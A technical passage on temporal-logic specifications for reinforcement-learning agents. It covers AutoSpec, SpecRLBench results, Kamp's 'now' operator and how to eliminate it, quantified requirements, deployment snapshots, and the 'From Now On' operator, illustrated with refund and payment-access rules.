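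AutoSpec works with SpectRL, a language for tasks such as "reach B while avoiding O, then reach C". It turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions. Each edge is a smaller task of getting from one region to the next without entering an unsafe area, and a separate algorithm trains a policy for it. If an edge's success rate is too low, AutoSpec uses the recorded runs to try four changes in turn: adjusting the target and unsafe regions, adding a waypoint, narrowing the starting region, and adding a detour through another region. It keeps the first change that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold.

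Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. They tested the procedures separately on navigation tasks, most of them in a building with nine rooms:

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal is a blocked room | shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | enlarge the unsafe region | 30% | 75% |
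| The route is too long for one policy | add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points cannot reach the goal | narrow the starting region | 40% | 80% |

In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from near zero to about 60% with DiRL, an algorithm that explores the edges in order. With LSTS, which spreads exploration over all edges at once, some edges had no successful runs for AutoSpec to learn from, so it could not help. In randomly generated 100-room buildings, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to 60%, while the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

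In the last row of the table, part of the gain may come from an easier test rather than a better policy, because narrowing the starting region removes the starting points from which the agent fails. The proof still holds, but it does not cover runs that begin outside the narrowed region, where a deployed agent may start.

### Formulas the agent has not seen

Company rules change, and training a new policy for each change takes a lot of compute. Several methods therefore train one policy on many formulas and give it the current formula as an input. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such policies handle new formulas. It has 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments, in which agents must reach some letters or coloured zones and avoid others. The paper compares five methods on formulas like those in training and on unfamiliar kinds, with 100 runs for each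 of five random seeds. The table shows success rates on familiar formulas, then on unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Letters on a grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

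LTL2Action, which did worst, feeds the whole remaining formula into a neural network, so a new formula gives the network an unfamiliar input. GenZ-LTL, from the same research group as the benchmark, gives the policy only the current subgoal, so a new formula becomes a new sequence of mostly familiar subgoals.

The unfamiliar formulas were also longer. GenZ-LTL took about twice as many steps to complete them, so both length and novelty probably explain some of the drop.

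Agents violated safety rules more often on endless tasks. In the grid of letters, when visiting one letter obliged the agent to visit others, GCRL-LTL broke a safety rule in 47% of runs, DeepLTL in 21% and GenZ-LTL in 1%. Of the three, only GenZ-LTL models safety constraints explicitly.

*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) extends this work and reports success on new formulas from all of LTL while building only the part of the automaton the agent needs. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the same kind of task to several agents, though one central planner still directs them.

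All the SpecRLBench tests used familiar basic statements in new combinations. Guo and colleagues list unseen basic statements as an open problem. A refund agent that has learned what counts as an approval might handle a new rule about approvals, but these results don't show that it could handle a rule about fraud checks if its training never included fraud checks.

### The start of the episode

These training methods all evaluate the formula from the start of an episode. Hasanbeig and colleagues define success for paths from the initial state, and in episodic training the agent returns to an initial state for each new episode. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also evaluates formulas from the start, as does *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) for signal temporal logic.

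A deployed agent may not start from a reset. It may take over open cases from a colleague or an earlier version of itself. Since its policy depends on the automaton state q, someone has to decide what q is at deployment.

On the refund trace, where d = 2, the choice of where to start the automaton changes the result. The four-state automaton forbids a refund before the first approval. If it has been running since position 0, the approval at that position has moved it to q₁, and the refund at position 3 completes the task. If it starts in q₀ at position 2, the same refund sends it into the trap. The agent's behaviour can change too, because its policy has learned to issue refunds in q₁ and ask for approval in q₀. Training doesn't settle whether an approval from before deployment should count.

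Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study agents that learn over one uninterrupted lifetime. They ran two earlier methods without resets, trying 200 combinations of settings for each task and training for 10 million steps each time, but on many tasks no combination worked. Their method found a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 on every task. It lets the agent reset the automaton, for a penalty, while the environment continues. It also maximizes the long-run average reward, so early steps don't count more than later ones.

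The method has two requirements that limit its use for deployed agents. Every state of the environment must be reachable from every other, so the method doesn't apply where an agent can make an irreversible mistake, such as a payment that nobody can recover. If the formula is true of a trace, it must also stay true when any finite sequence of events comes before that trace, as F *a* does. Otherwise, resetting the automaton could hide an earlier violation.

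Some formulas, such as G F *a*, are unaffected by adding or deleting events at the start, so it doesn't matter where evaluation begins. It does matter for the refund rule, because the refund at position 3 depends on an approval from before deployment.

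## Saying "now" in a requirement and rewriting it without the word

Suppose the company doesn't want the refund agent to gain access to a payment tool after deployment. Its rule is "the agent never holds payment access unless it holds it now", where "now" is the deployment moment d. An agent without access at d must never get it, but one with access at d may keep it, or lose it and get it back.

Let p stand for "the agent holds payment access". The formula G(p → p) does not express the rule, because it is true of every trace. The second p should be evaluated at the present moment, d, but G evaluates both occurrences of p at later positions. The logician Hans Kamp introduced an operator N that returns evaluation to the present moment, so the rule can be written as G(p → Np).

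This formula is equivalent at d to p ∨ G¬p, which has no operator for "now". Every formula of propositional temporal logic can be rewritten without that operator, but some requirements with quantifiers cannot. The rewritten formula is equivalent to the original only at d, and it can be extremely long.

### The present tense needs no operator

The requirement "the agent holds payment access" is just p, evaluated at d. A bare statement already concerns the evaluation point, so adding N changes nothing. Sun and Guo (2021) recount in *A Note on the Redundancy of "Now" Operator* that Arthur Prior compared "I am sitting down" with "It is now the case that I am sitting down". Anyone who can truly say one can truly say the other at the same moment. In 1957 Prior considered a "now" operator redundant.

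The word "now" matters when it appears inside another temporal expression. *Formal properties of now revisited* (Stojnić and Altshuler, 2021) discusses one of Kamp's examples, "I learned last week that there would now be an earthquake". The word "now" places the earthquake at the time of speaking. Without it, the sentence could be true even if the earthquake had already happened a few days before.

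Requirements for agents behave the same way. These formulas are all for evaluation at d:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent holds payment access | p |
| The agent holds payment access now or later | F p |
| The agent never holds payment access unless it holds it now | G(p → Np) |
| Every refund from now on needs an approval that exists by now | G(*refund* → N O *approval*) |

In the last formula, N returns evaluation to d, and O then looks back from there. On the refund trace, where d = 2, there is an approval at position 0, so the refunds at 3 and 5 are both allowed. Without that approval, both refunds would violate the requirement. The approval at 4 comes before the refund at 5 but after deployment, so it wouldn't count. The ordinary refund rule, G(*refund* → O *approval*), would accept it for the refund at 5.

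### Two positions instead of one

On 4 December 1967, Kamp sent Prior notes from a seminar on the logic of "now", according to *Arthur Prior and 'Now'* (2016). Kamp proposed evaluating a formula relative to two moments. Prior explained the idea the next year with the phrase "From b it is the case at a that p", which *A.N. Prior on double indexing* (2009) quotes. Temporal operators can change a but never b.

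For traces, this means replacing σ, i ⊨ φ with σ, d, i ⊨ φ, or "φ is true at position i of σ, with d as the present moment". The clauses for the earlier operators stay as they were and pass d along unchanged. For example:

- σ, d, i ⊨ p when the labelling function makes p true at i.
- σ, d, i ⊨ G φ when σ, d, j ⊨ φ for every j ≥ i.
- σ, d, i ⊨ N φ when σ, d, d ⊨ φ.

Position i doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the last clause, so on a given trace with a given d, Nφ is either true at every position or false at every position. The elimination proof depends on this.

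Evaluation at deployment starts with i = d. In the following trace, the agent has payment access during testing, loses it before it is deployed at position 2, and regains it for position 4 only.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 (d) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false | false | true | false |
| Np | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| p → Np | false | false | true | true | false | true |
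| G(p → Np) | false | false | false | false | false | true |

The requirement is false at d because of the access at position 4. The access at positions 0 and 1 doesn't affect this verdict, since G covers only the current position and later ones.

### Rewriting the payment rule

In *Indexical Hybrid Tense Logic*, Blackburn and Jørgensen report a short elimination argument by Balder ten Cate. It has only two cases, because Np is either true throughout the trace or false throughout it.

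1. If Np is true, replace it with "true" inside the formula. G(p → *true*) holds on every trace, so the requirement is met.
2. If Np is false, replace it with "false". G(p → *false*) means G¬p, so the agent must not have access at any position from the current one onwards.

Joining the cases gives Np ∨ (¬Np ∧ G¬p), which simplifies to Np ∨ G¬p. This is equivalent to the original formula at every position. Now N no longer stands inside G, and at d itself Np has the same truth value as p. So at d the requirement is

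p ∨ G¬p

or "the agent has payment access, or it doesn't have it from here on". The approval requirement works in the same way and becomes O *approval* ∨ G¬*refund*.

Sun and Guo give a different proof, based on one by the logician John Burgess, that moves N out of G directly. In the payment rule, p → Np is the same as ¬p ∨ Np. Since Np doesn't vary with position, G(¬p ∨ Np) is equivalent to G¬p ∨ Np. This method is quicker for simple formulas, but the general proof first has to put everything inside G or its past counterpart into a normal form.

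Their proof also covers the case where time may end. They use Prior's F, which refers only to strictly later moments, and rewrite FNp as F⊤ ∧ p, where ⊤ is "true". F⊤ means that there is a later moment. In LTL, F includes the current position, so FNp at d is just p. The strong "next" of LTLf again needs the extra condition. XNp becomes X *true* ∧ p, which means that the session has at least one more position and the agent has payment access at d.

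### The general proof

Let φ be any formula that contains a part of the form Nψ. Write φ[Nψ := *true*] for the result of replacing that part with "true", and similarly for "false". Ten Cate's observation is that φ is equivalent to

(Nψ ∧ φ[Nψ := *true*]) ∨ (¬Nψ ∧ φ[Nψ := *false*])

To see why, fix a trace and a deployment moment. If Nψ is true, it is true at every position, so replacing it with "true" cannot change the value of φ anywhere. If Nψ is false, the same goes for replacing it with "false". (The formula printed in Blackburn and Jørgensen's paper has no ¬Nψ, and its brackets seem misplaced. Taken literally, it would be false whenever Nψ is false.)

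The complete procedure is:

1. Choose a part Nψ such that ψ itself contains no N.
2. Apply the equivalence. The new copies of Nψ stand outside all temporal operators, and the two altered copies of φ each contain one fewer distinct N-part.
3. Repeat this inside the altered copies until no N stands inside a temporal operator or another N.
4. Replace every remaining Nψ with ψ.

Steps 1 to 3 preserve the formula's truth value at every position. Step 4 preserves it at d, because Nψ and ψ have the same truth value there. The resulting formula contains no N and is equivalent to the original at d, which completes the proof.

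Blackburn and Jørgensen state the result for a language with operators for the past and the future and names for particular moments. The argument extends to X, U, Y and S because it requires only that an operator pass on d and the trace unchanged. It doesn't cover an operator that discards the start of the trace, because such an operator could discard d as well.

Suppose a requirement mentions both deployment and the last security audit, and uses an operator @a to move evaluation to the audit. The same case split moves @a out of the other operators, but replacing @aψ with ψ at the end is correct only at the audit. At d, whoever writes the requirement can therefore drop N but still needs @a, unless the two moments coincide.

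### Correct only at deployment

The last step is easy to misuse. On the payment trace, the three versions of the rule have these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 (d) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(p → Np) | false | false | false | false | false | true |
| Np ∨ G¬p | false | false | false | false | false | true |
| p ∨ G¬p | true | true | false | false | true | true |

The first two rows agree everywhere. The third agrees with them at d but not at 0, 1 or 4. A tool that evaluates every formula from position 0 would accept this trace if given p ∨ G¬p, because the agent had payment access during testing. A checker that re-evaluated the formula at position 4, when the agent regains the forbidden access, would accept the trace too.

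No formula without N matches Np at all positions for every choice of d. Blackburn and Jørgensen prove that the truth value of a formula without "now" cannot depend on which moment counts as now. On the payment trace, Np is false at position 4 when d = 2. If deployment had been at position 1, Np would be true at position 4, because the agent had access at position 1. A formula without N has the same value at position 4 in both cases, so it must differ from Np in one of them.

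This argument assumes that d can vary while the labels stay the same. If deployment is always at position 0, past operators can identify it, and O(¬Y *true* ∧ p) has the same truth value as Np at every position.

Another solution is to have the labelling function mark the deployment moment with a basic statement *deploy*, true at d and nowhere else. Prior used a similar device, a special name n for the present moment, and Blackburn and Jørgensen have a basic symbol *now* that is true only at the time of utterance. With the marker, Nψ is equivalent at every position to

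O F(*deploy* ∧ ψ)

O can go back as far as position 0, and from there F can reach any position in the trace. *deploy* is true only at position d, so ψ has to be true there. This doesn't conflict with the proof above, because here moving the deployment moment also changes the labels.

The marker also lets us evaluate the rewritten rule at position 0, as G(*deploy* → (p ∨ G¬p)). This formula has no past operators, and it is correctly false at position 0 of the payment trace. But if the log contains no deployment event, the formula is true whatever the agent does, so a missing marker would hide a violation.

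### How long the rewriting can get

The payment rule became slightly shorter without N, but each distinct N-part can double the number of cases. Suppose the agent has n permission switches, p₁ to pₙ, and p₀ still stands for payment access. The company requires that whenever the n switches are set as they were at deployment, payment access is also as it was at deployment:

G((p₁ ↔ Np₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ Npₙ) → (p₀ ↔ Np₀))

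For n = 2, there are three N-parts and eight cases. In one of them, p₁ and p₀ are true at deployment and p₂ is false, and the rest of the formula reduces to G((p₁ ∧ ¬p₂) → p₀). The number of cases rises to 2,048 for n = 10 and about two million for n = 20, while the original formula grows only in proportion to n.

A cleverer method might conceivably avoid this growth. A theorem by Laroussinie and colleagues implies that it can't if the result must be in LTL with only future operators. The theorem itself concerns past operators, not Kamp's N, so applying it to N is an inference. Their formula ψₙ, in the notation used here, is

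G(⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O(¬Y *true* ∧ pᵢ)) → (p₀ ↔ O(¬Y *true* ∧ p₀)))

where i runs from 1 to n. As before, O(¬Y *true* ∧ pᵢ) gives the initial setting of switch i. When d = 0, that is exactly Npᵢ, so ψₙ and the company's requirement are equivalent.

Theorem 3.1 of their paper states that LTL with past operators can be exponentially more succinct than LTL without them. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let φₙ be a future-only formula that agrees with ψₙ at position 0 of every trace.
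2. Because φₙ has no past operators, it treats any position as if it were the start. G φₙ therefore means that any two positions that agree on p₁ to pₙ also agree on p₀.
3. As in the LTLf argument about permission switches, an automaton for this property needs a number of states doubly exponential in n, here because it has to remember which value of p₀ came with each setting. The length of φₙ must therefore grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ.

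The bound in the last step comes from earlier work by Etessami, Vardi and Wilke.

A future-only rewriting of the company's requirement that is correct at d must also be correct when d = 0. It is then one of the formulas φₙ in this proof, so its length must be exponential in n. Storing repeated parts only once doesn't help, because φₙ has exponentially many different parts, as Laroussinie and colleagues show. Ten Cate's method is therefore close to the best possible for this requirement, since it produces 2ⁿ⁺¹ cases, each with a length roughly proportional to n.

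Whether past operators help depends on what is known about d. If d is always 0, ψₙ is a short rewriting. If d can be any position and *deploy* marks it, replacing each Npᵢ with O F(*deploy* ∧ pᵢ) keeps the formula short. If nothing marks d, any formula χ without N that expresses the requirement correctly wherever d is must be exponentially long. This is because G χ, evaluated at position 0, again means that any two positions that agree on p₁ to pₙ agree on p₀, and the paper's next theorem uses the fact that this property needs a formula of exponential length even with past operators.

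| Deployment moment | Operators in the rewriting | Length for n switches |
|---|---|---|
| always position 0 | future only | exponential |
| always position 0 | past and future | proportional to n |
| any position, unmarked | past and future | exponential |
| any position, marked | past and future | proportional to n |

These requirements can be written without the word "now", but replacing it with a marker for deployment is usually more practical. The marker leaves past operators in the formula, and how much longer a formula can become when they are removed is not well understood in general. Laroussinie and colleagues note that the growth under Gabbay's direct translation is not bounded by any fixed number of nested exponentials. They thought in 2002 that such a bound would follow from known translations of automata into LTL. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022)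 still described one as unknown. It also reported that an upper bound in an earlier paper was wrong, as that paper's author had confirmed, though the paper's lower bound stands.

A checker doesn't need this translation, because Lidell and Piterman convert LTL with past operators directly into automata of asymptotically optimal size.

At deployment, the checker can more simply look up the n + 1 settings at d, replace each N-part with "true" or "false", and continue with the one case that applies. The 2,048 cases for 10 switches are necessary only if someone has to write the complete formula before the settings are known, for example to train a policy in advance. The shortcut works only if each N-part concerns the present or the past. Nobody can look up at d the value of N F *audit*, "there is an audit now or later".

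### When "now" doesn't mean deployment

Before using N, an author has to know that "now" in a policy refers to the deployment moment. In ordinary English, it often refers to some other time. Stojnić and Altshuler cite a finding that "now" occurs most frequently with the past tense. In one of their examples, someone stopped talking to his friends "because he was now a big shot politician". Here "now" refers to the time he stopped talking to them, and he may have left politics before anyone said the sentence.

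Stojnić and Altshuler propose that "now" refers to the state resulting from the most prominent event, and that the way the sentences of a text connect determines which event that is. Their evidence comes from novels and everyday sentences, not from company policies, but policies describe sequences of events too. Consider the rule "After a promotion, the agent may use only the tools it is now cleared for." If *use* means that the agent uses a certain tool and *cleared* that it has clearance for that tool, the rule has at least three readings:

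- The agent needs clearance at deployment: G(*use* → N *cleared*), for an agent whose promotion came before d.
- The agent needs clearance when it uses the tool: G(*use* → *cleared*).
- The agent needs the clearance that the promotion gave it, even if its clearances change later.

Stojnić and Altshuler's account favours the last reading, because the promotion is the most prominent event. Kamp's N fits only the first reading. A person or language model that translated every "now" as N would therefore get some policies wrong, and the mistake would not be visible in the formula.

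An example session can distinguish the readings. Suppose the agent has no clearance for the payment tool at deployment, gets it in a promotion a week later, and uses the tool the next day. Under the formula with N, that use is a violation even though the promotion allowed it. The policy's author can settle whether N belongs in the formula by saying whether this session is acceptable. Distinguishing the other two readings takes one more event, such as the agent losing its clearance between the promotion and the use.

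## "Now" in requirements about individual accounts or users

The method for removing N works because Np is either true throughout a trace or false throughout it. The method can fail when there are many accounts, because "x is open now" may be true of one account and false of another.

Suppose a company uses an agent to close customer accounts. An old contract insures the accounts that are open at deployment, and the company can cancel it only at a moment when all of them are closed. Accounts opened later have a different insurer. The requirement is "at some later moment, every account open now is closed":

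F ∀x (N *open*(x) → *closed*(x))

An author who wants to avoid N might write this instead:

∀x (*open*(x) → F *closed*(x))

This means that each account open at d is closed at some point, but different accounts may be closed at different points. In the following trace, the company deploys the agent at position 2, and nothing changes after position 5.

| Position | 2 (d) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
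| Account A | open | closed | open | open |
| Account B | open | open | open | closed |

The formula without N is true at d, because A is closed at 3 and B at 5. The formula with N is false, because A has reopened by the time B closes, so the company can never cancel the contract.

Deleting N doesn't work either, because F ∀x (*open*(x) → *closed*(x)) requires a moment when no accounts are open. A new account C could make it false even if A and B had both closed for good. *In Defense of Implicit Times* (Rey Sampedro, 2016) compares the same three forms for the sentence "One day, all persons now alive will be dead".

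### Which quantified requirements need N

Some requirements with quantifiers are still easy to rewrite. Take the payment rule for many users, "no user ever holds payment access unless that user holds it now":

G ∀x (p(x) → N p(x))

If x ranges over the same users at every position, the order of G and ∀x doesn't matter. The propositional method then applies to each user separately, and at d the rule becomes ∀x (p(x) ∨ G¬p(x)).

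F and ∃x can swap places too, and so can the past operator P ("at some earlier moment") and ∃x. Kamp missed this in an example meant to show that N is necessary, "A child was born who will become ruler of the world". Kamp's analysis put N inside P ∃x. Rey Sampedro points out that moving ∃x to the front makes N unnecessary:

∃x (P(*child*(x) ∧ *born*(x)) ∧ F *ruler*(x))

F and ∀x can't swap places, as the two accounts show, and neither can G and ∃x. The formula G ∃x (N *cleared*(x) ∧ *on_duty*(x)) means that at every moment, someone is on duty who has clearance now. Different people can cover different shifts, but with ∃x at the front, one person would have to be on duty forever. In these formulas, the truth value of the N-part depends on x, and the quantifier that supplies x is inside the temporal operator, so we can't replace the N-part with a single truth value.

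### The argument for time variables

Kamp's example was faulty, but Kamp also proved in 1971 that N is not redundant in first-order temporal logic. In a 1973 dissertation, Frank Vlach argued that N is not enough either. Suppose the company requires that after every audit there is a moment when every account open at that audit is closed. N would return to deployment instead of the audit. Vlach's operator K stores the current position, and R ("then") returns to the stored one:

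G(*audit* → K F ∀x (R *open*(x) → *closed*(x)))

Philosophers and linguists have often used these results to argue against temporal operators in general. With explicit variables for times, the insurance requirement needs no special operator, because d is just the name of a time:

∃t (t ≥ d ∧ ∀x (*open*(x, d) → *closed*(x, t)))

The logician Johan van Benthem argued in 1977 that expressing new sentences would keep requiring more operators, and that a system with enough of them would be "a typographical variant of predicate logic". Max Cresswell made a similar case in 1990. One of his examples, adapted to accounts, is "there will be two moments such that every account open now is closed at the first or frozen at the second". This sentence involves three times, and adding more alternatives would add more times.

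Rey Sampedro replies that such sentences mention times explicitly, so a defender of operators can use time variables for them and keep operators for tenses and words like "now". This is a reasonable defence of a theory of English, but it matters less to someone writing requirements, who can use whichever notation is clearer.

Van Benthem and Cresswell were right that there is no natural limit to how many stored times a language may need. In *On the Expressive Power of First-Order Modal Logic with Two-Dimensional Operators*, Kocurek proves that a language that can store two reference points can express things that a language with only one cannot, and explains how to extend the proof to any number.

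### How much "now" adds

A logician can prove that a requirement needs N by finding two histories that satisfy the same formulas without N, but only one of which satisfies the requirement. A bisimulation game tests whether two histories satisfy the same formulas without N. A challenger picks an account in one history or moves to another moment there, and a defender has to match the move in the other history. After each move, matching accounts must have the same properties at the current moments in their histories. If the defender can continue forever, no formula without N distinguishes the histories.

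Kocurek's proof carries over to accounts. At d, infinitely many accounts are open and infinitely many are closed. The first history has no moment at which all the accounts open at d are closed. The second has such moments, so it meets the insurance requirement. When the challenger moves to one of them, the players have picked only finitely many accounts. The defender can therefore choose a moment in the first history at which all the accounts open at d are closed except some that nobody has picked.

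N gives the challenger one more move, a return to d in both histories, which is enough to win. The challenger first picks an exception, an account that was open at d and is open again. The defender has to match it with an open account in the second history, but every account open there was closed at d. When the challenger returns both histories to d, the first account is open and the second is closed.

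In 2015, Igor Yanovich used this kind of game to measure how much "now" and "then" add to a language's expressive power, meaning which models its formulas can distinguish. Yanovich's abstract concludes that these operators increase it "quite mildly". According to Rey Sampedro, even a language with infinitely many of them is weaker than one with full quantification over times. Many philosophers and linguists had believed otherwise because they misread a result of Cresswell's, whose language also had an operator for "at some point, anywhere". Kocurek found that a simple formula without "now" distinguishes two models that Yanovich had treated as equivalent, but used other models to confirm the claim they were meant to support.

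These results need care when applied to an agent's trace. With past operators, O F φ already means "φ is true somewhere in the trace", so the description "quite mildly" may not apply. Kocurek's temporal histories also have no first moment, whereas a trace starts at position 0. If deployment is always at that position, O(¬Y *true* ∧ *open*(x)) can replace N *open*(x), as in the propositional case. The proof also uses infinitely many accounts, and Kocurek leaves open whether the results hold for finitely many.

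### Meyer's sets

Meyer (2009), in *‘Now’ and ‘Then’ in Tense Logic*, replies to Kamp and Vlach that "now" and "then" can be eliminated if the logic has enough quantificational structure. What Meyer adds is a predicate for set membership, ∈, and quantifiers over sets. With these, the insurance requirement can be written without N:

∃s (∀x (x ∈ s ↔ *open*(x)) ∧ F ∀x (x ∈ s → *closed*(x)))

The first part makes s the set of accounts open at d. Membership in s doesn't change over time, so s still contains those accounts when F moves evaluation to a later position.

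This doesn't contradict Kamp's proof, which concerns a language without sets. Yanovich objects that the addition is far stronger than the operators it replaces, because quantifying over sets goes beyond first-order logic. That extra strength is a drawback of Meyer's reply as a defence of temporal logic, even though the reply uses no variables for times.

Cresswell later did without sets as well. *Temporal reference in linear tense logic* (2010) adds one axiom and a designated predicate that let ordinary individual variables refer to times. A formula about an agent could similarly identify a moment by the log entry recorded then, if the entry has a unique timestamp.

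### Expanding a fixed list

If the company knows all the accounts in advance, it can replace the quantifier with a list. For A and B, the requirement becomes

F((N *open*(A) → *closed*(A)) ∧ (N *open*(B) → *closed*(B)))

This is a propositional formula, so the case method works again. The cases are the possible sets of accounts open at d:

| Open at d | Remaining requirement |
|---|---|
| A and B | F(*closed*(A) ∧ *closed*(B)) |
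| only A | F *closed*(A) |
| only B | F *closed*(B) |
| neither | none |

There are again 2ⁿ cases for n accounts, one for each possible set s in Meyer's formula, but a checker that waits until d needs only the case that applies. If 300 accounts are open, that case is a single F with 300 statements inside it.

The list must include every account that could affect the verdict. For the insurance requirement, a list made at d is enough, because an account created later was not open at d. For the payment rule, the list must also include users who join after deployment, because they had no access at d and must never get it.

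### Taking a snapshot at deployment

When a full expansion is impractical, a program can record the open accounts at d and store them under a name, such as *open_at_d*. The requirement becomes

F ∀x (x ∈ *open_at_d* → *closed*(x))

Agent checkers already store values in this way. In ContrAgent, the contract checker by Xiao and colleagues, a "context key" holds a fact that later checks need, such as the caller's identity. One predicate tests whether a field of a tool call equals the stored value, and another tests whether a field's values belong to a given set. The second could enforce the rule that the agent may close only accounts that were open at deployment, using *open_at_d* as the set. The checker makes these comparisons before it evaluates the temporal formula, so the formula's automaton doesn't grow with the stored data.

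Checking the insurance requirement takes more information than the fields of a call contain. The labelling function would have to look up every listed account and decide at each position whether they are all closed. The formula could then be F *all_closed*. Xiao and colleagues excluded rules that depend on facts from the environment's database from one of their tests. This requirement would be such a rule unless a tool result reported the account statuses.

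Which snapshot errors are dangerous depends on the requirement. If the snapshot in the example leaves out B, the requirement appears to be met at position 3, when A closes, and the company might cancel the insurance while B is still open. For the rule about which accounts the agent may close, the same omission would only block a legitimate closure, but an extra account on the list could let the agent close one it shouldn't.

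The timing of the reads can also cause errors. Suppose the program reads A as open, a customer then closes A and opens B, and the program then reads B as open. The list now contains two accounts that were never open together. This can't happen if the database serves all the reads from one consistent version. The program also has to take the snapshot at d. If it waits for the agent's first tool call, it treats any changes since d as if they had already happened at deployment.

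The agent must not be able to edit the list, because it could otherwise meet the requirement by removing accounts. Deleting the accounts can have the same effect if x ranges only over accounts that exist at the current position. Kocurek's logic has separate quantifiers for things that exist at the point of evaluation and for everything that exists at any point, and a requirement about closures should use the second kind. The company must also not reuse account numbers. If it gives A's old number to a new customer, the checker will confuse the two.

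The *deploy* marker also works with quantifiers. In the original formula, O F(*deploy* ∧ *open*(x)) can replace N *open*(x). This avoids a separate list, but the log must preserve every account's status at d, so it has to be as complete and as well protected as a snapshot.

Both devices move "now" from the formula into the labelling function rather than removing it, so someone reading the formula won't see a mistake about d. The formula no longer contains N, but *open_at_d* has the right meaning only if a program ran at the right moment, and *deploy* only if the labelling function marked the right position. Meyer's formula does remove "now", because it refers to whichever accounts are open where evaluation starts. It is therefore correct only at d. At position 3 of the example it refers only to B, which closes at 5, so it is true. The snapshot formula still refers to both accounts at position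 3 and is correctly false.

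## Requirements that ignore everything before deployment

Kamp's N returns evaluation to the deployment moment, but past operators can still reach the earlier part of the trace. On the refund trace, where d = 2, the rule G(*refund* → O *approval*) is true at d because the approval at position 0 covers the refund at position 3. That approval dates from testing, and if the supervisor was only approving made-up orders, the company probably doesn't want it to cover real refunds.

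If we delete positions 0 and 1 and evaluate the same rule on the rest, the rule is false because no approval occurs between deployment and the refund at 3. The refund at 5 is still allowed because of the approval at 4.

### An operator that discards the past

Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995), in *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past*, introduced an operator that makes this cut inside a formula. They call it "From Now On". It is written N* here to distinguish it from Kamp's N, and its clause is:

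σ, i ⊨ N* φ when σⁱ, 0 ⊨ φ

where σⁱ is the part of the trace from position i onwards, renumbered so that i becomes 0. The stricter refund rule is N* G(*refund* → O *approval*), evaluated at d. A checker that always starts at position 0 can use G(*deploy* → N* G(*refund* → O *approval*)) if the log marks deployment.

Laroussinie and colleagues explain the operator with an alarm that has a reset button. They compare three formulas:

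1. G(*alarm* → O *problem*)
2. G(*reset* → G(*alarm* → O *problem*))
3. G(*reset* → N* G(*alarm* → O *problem*))

The first formula means that whenever the alarm rings, a problem has occurred earlier or at the same time. The second is meant to apply this requirement afresh after each reset, but it fails to do so. Suppose there is a problem at position 0, a reset at 1 and an alarm at 2. The second formula is true because O also covers positions before the reset. It is true whenever the first one is, so it adds nothing. The third formula is false on this trace, as intended, because it discards the past at each reset. If there are several resets, it requires a problem since the latest one.

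For an agent, *reset* could mark each new version of the model. Approvals would then lapse with every update.

### How it differs from Kamp's "now"

Both papers have a footnote denying any connection with Kamp's operator. N moves evaluation to d and keeps the past. N* leaves evaluation where it is and discards the past. On the refund trace, they give different results for O *approval*:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 (d) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
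|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O *approval* | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| N O *approval* | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| N* O *approval* | true | false | false | false | true | false |

The last row is true only where there is an approval at that very position, since N* leaves O nothing earlier to find.

Confusing the two operators can make a rule useless. The payment rule from earlier, G(p → N p), forbids the agent from gaining payment access after deployment. Replacing N with N* gives G(p → N* p), which forbids nothing because N* p has the same truth value as p.

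### Removing the operator

The two papers give these laws, where ≡ means "has the same truth value at every position of every trace":

| Law | Reason |
|---|---|
| N* (φ ∧ ψ) ≡ N* φ ∧ N* ψ | both sides use the same shortened trace |
| N* ¬φ ≡ ¬N* φ | likewise |
| N* N* φ ≡ N* φ | after the first cut, there is no past left to discard |
| N* Y φ ≡ *false* | the first position has no previous one |
| N* (φ S ψ) ≡ N* ψ | S can look back no further than the current position |
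| N* O φ ≡ N* φ | O is a special case of S |
| N* φ ≡ φ, if φ has no past operators | φ never looked at the past |

By the last law, a rule with only future operators already ignores everything before d when a checker evaluates it at d. Anyone who writes rules this way therefore discards the test-time history, perhaps without noticing.

The laws don't apply directly to a past operator inside G. N* G(*refund* → O *approval*) is not equivalent to G(*refund* → *approval*), which would require an approval in the same step as each refund. A theorem by Gabbay solves this problem. It states that every formula of LTL with past operators is equivalent, at every position, to a separated one, in which "and", "or" and "not" connect parts that each look only at the past or only at the future. The refund rule in separated form is

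O *approval* ∨ (¬*refund* W *approval*)

Either there has already been an approval, which covers all later refunds, or there must be no refund until one comes. Now the laws apply:

1. N* goes inside the "or": N* O *approval* ∨ N* (¬*refund* W *approval*).
2. The first part becomes *approval*, and the second loses its N*: *approval* ∨ (¬*refund* W *approval*).
3. The W formula is already true wherever there is an approval, so ¬*refund* W *approval* is enough.

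This "weak until" version of the refund rule ignores the approval given before deployment, so at deployment it gave a different result from the version with O.

The same method removes every N* from any formula, starting with the innermost, and the result matches the original at every position. If the formula also has past operators outside any N*, a translator has to separate it again to reach plain future LTL, then replace Y φ with false and φ S ψ with ψ. These replacements are valid only at position 0, so in general the final formula is guaranteed to match the original only there.

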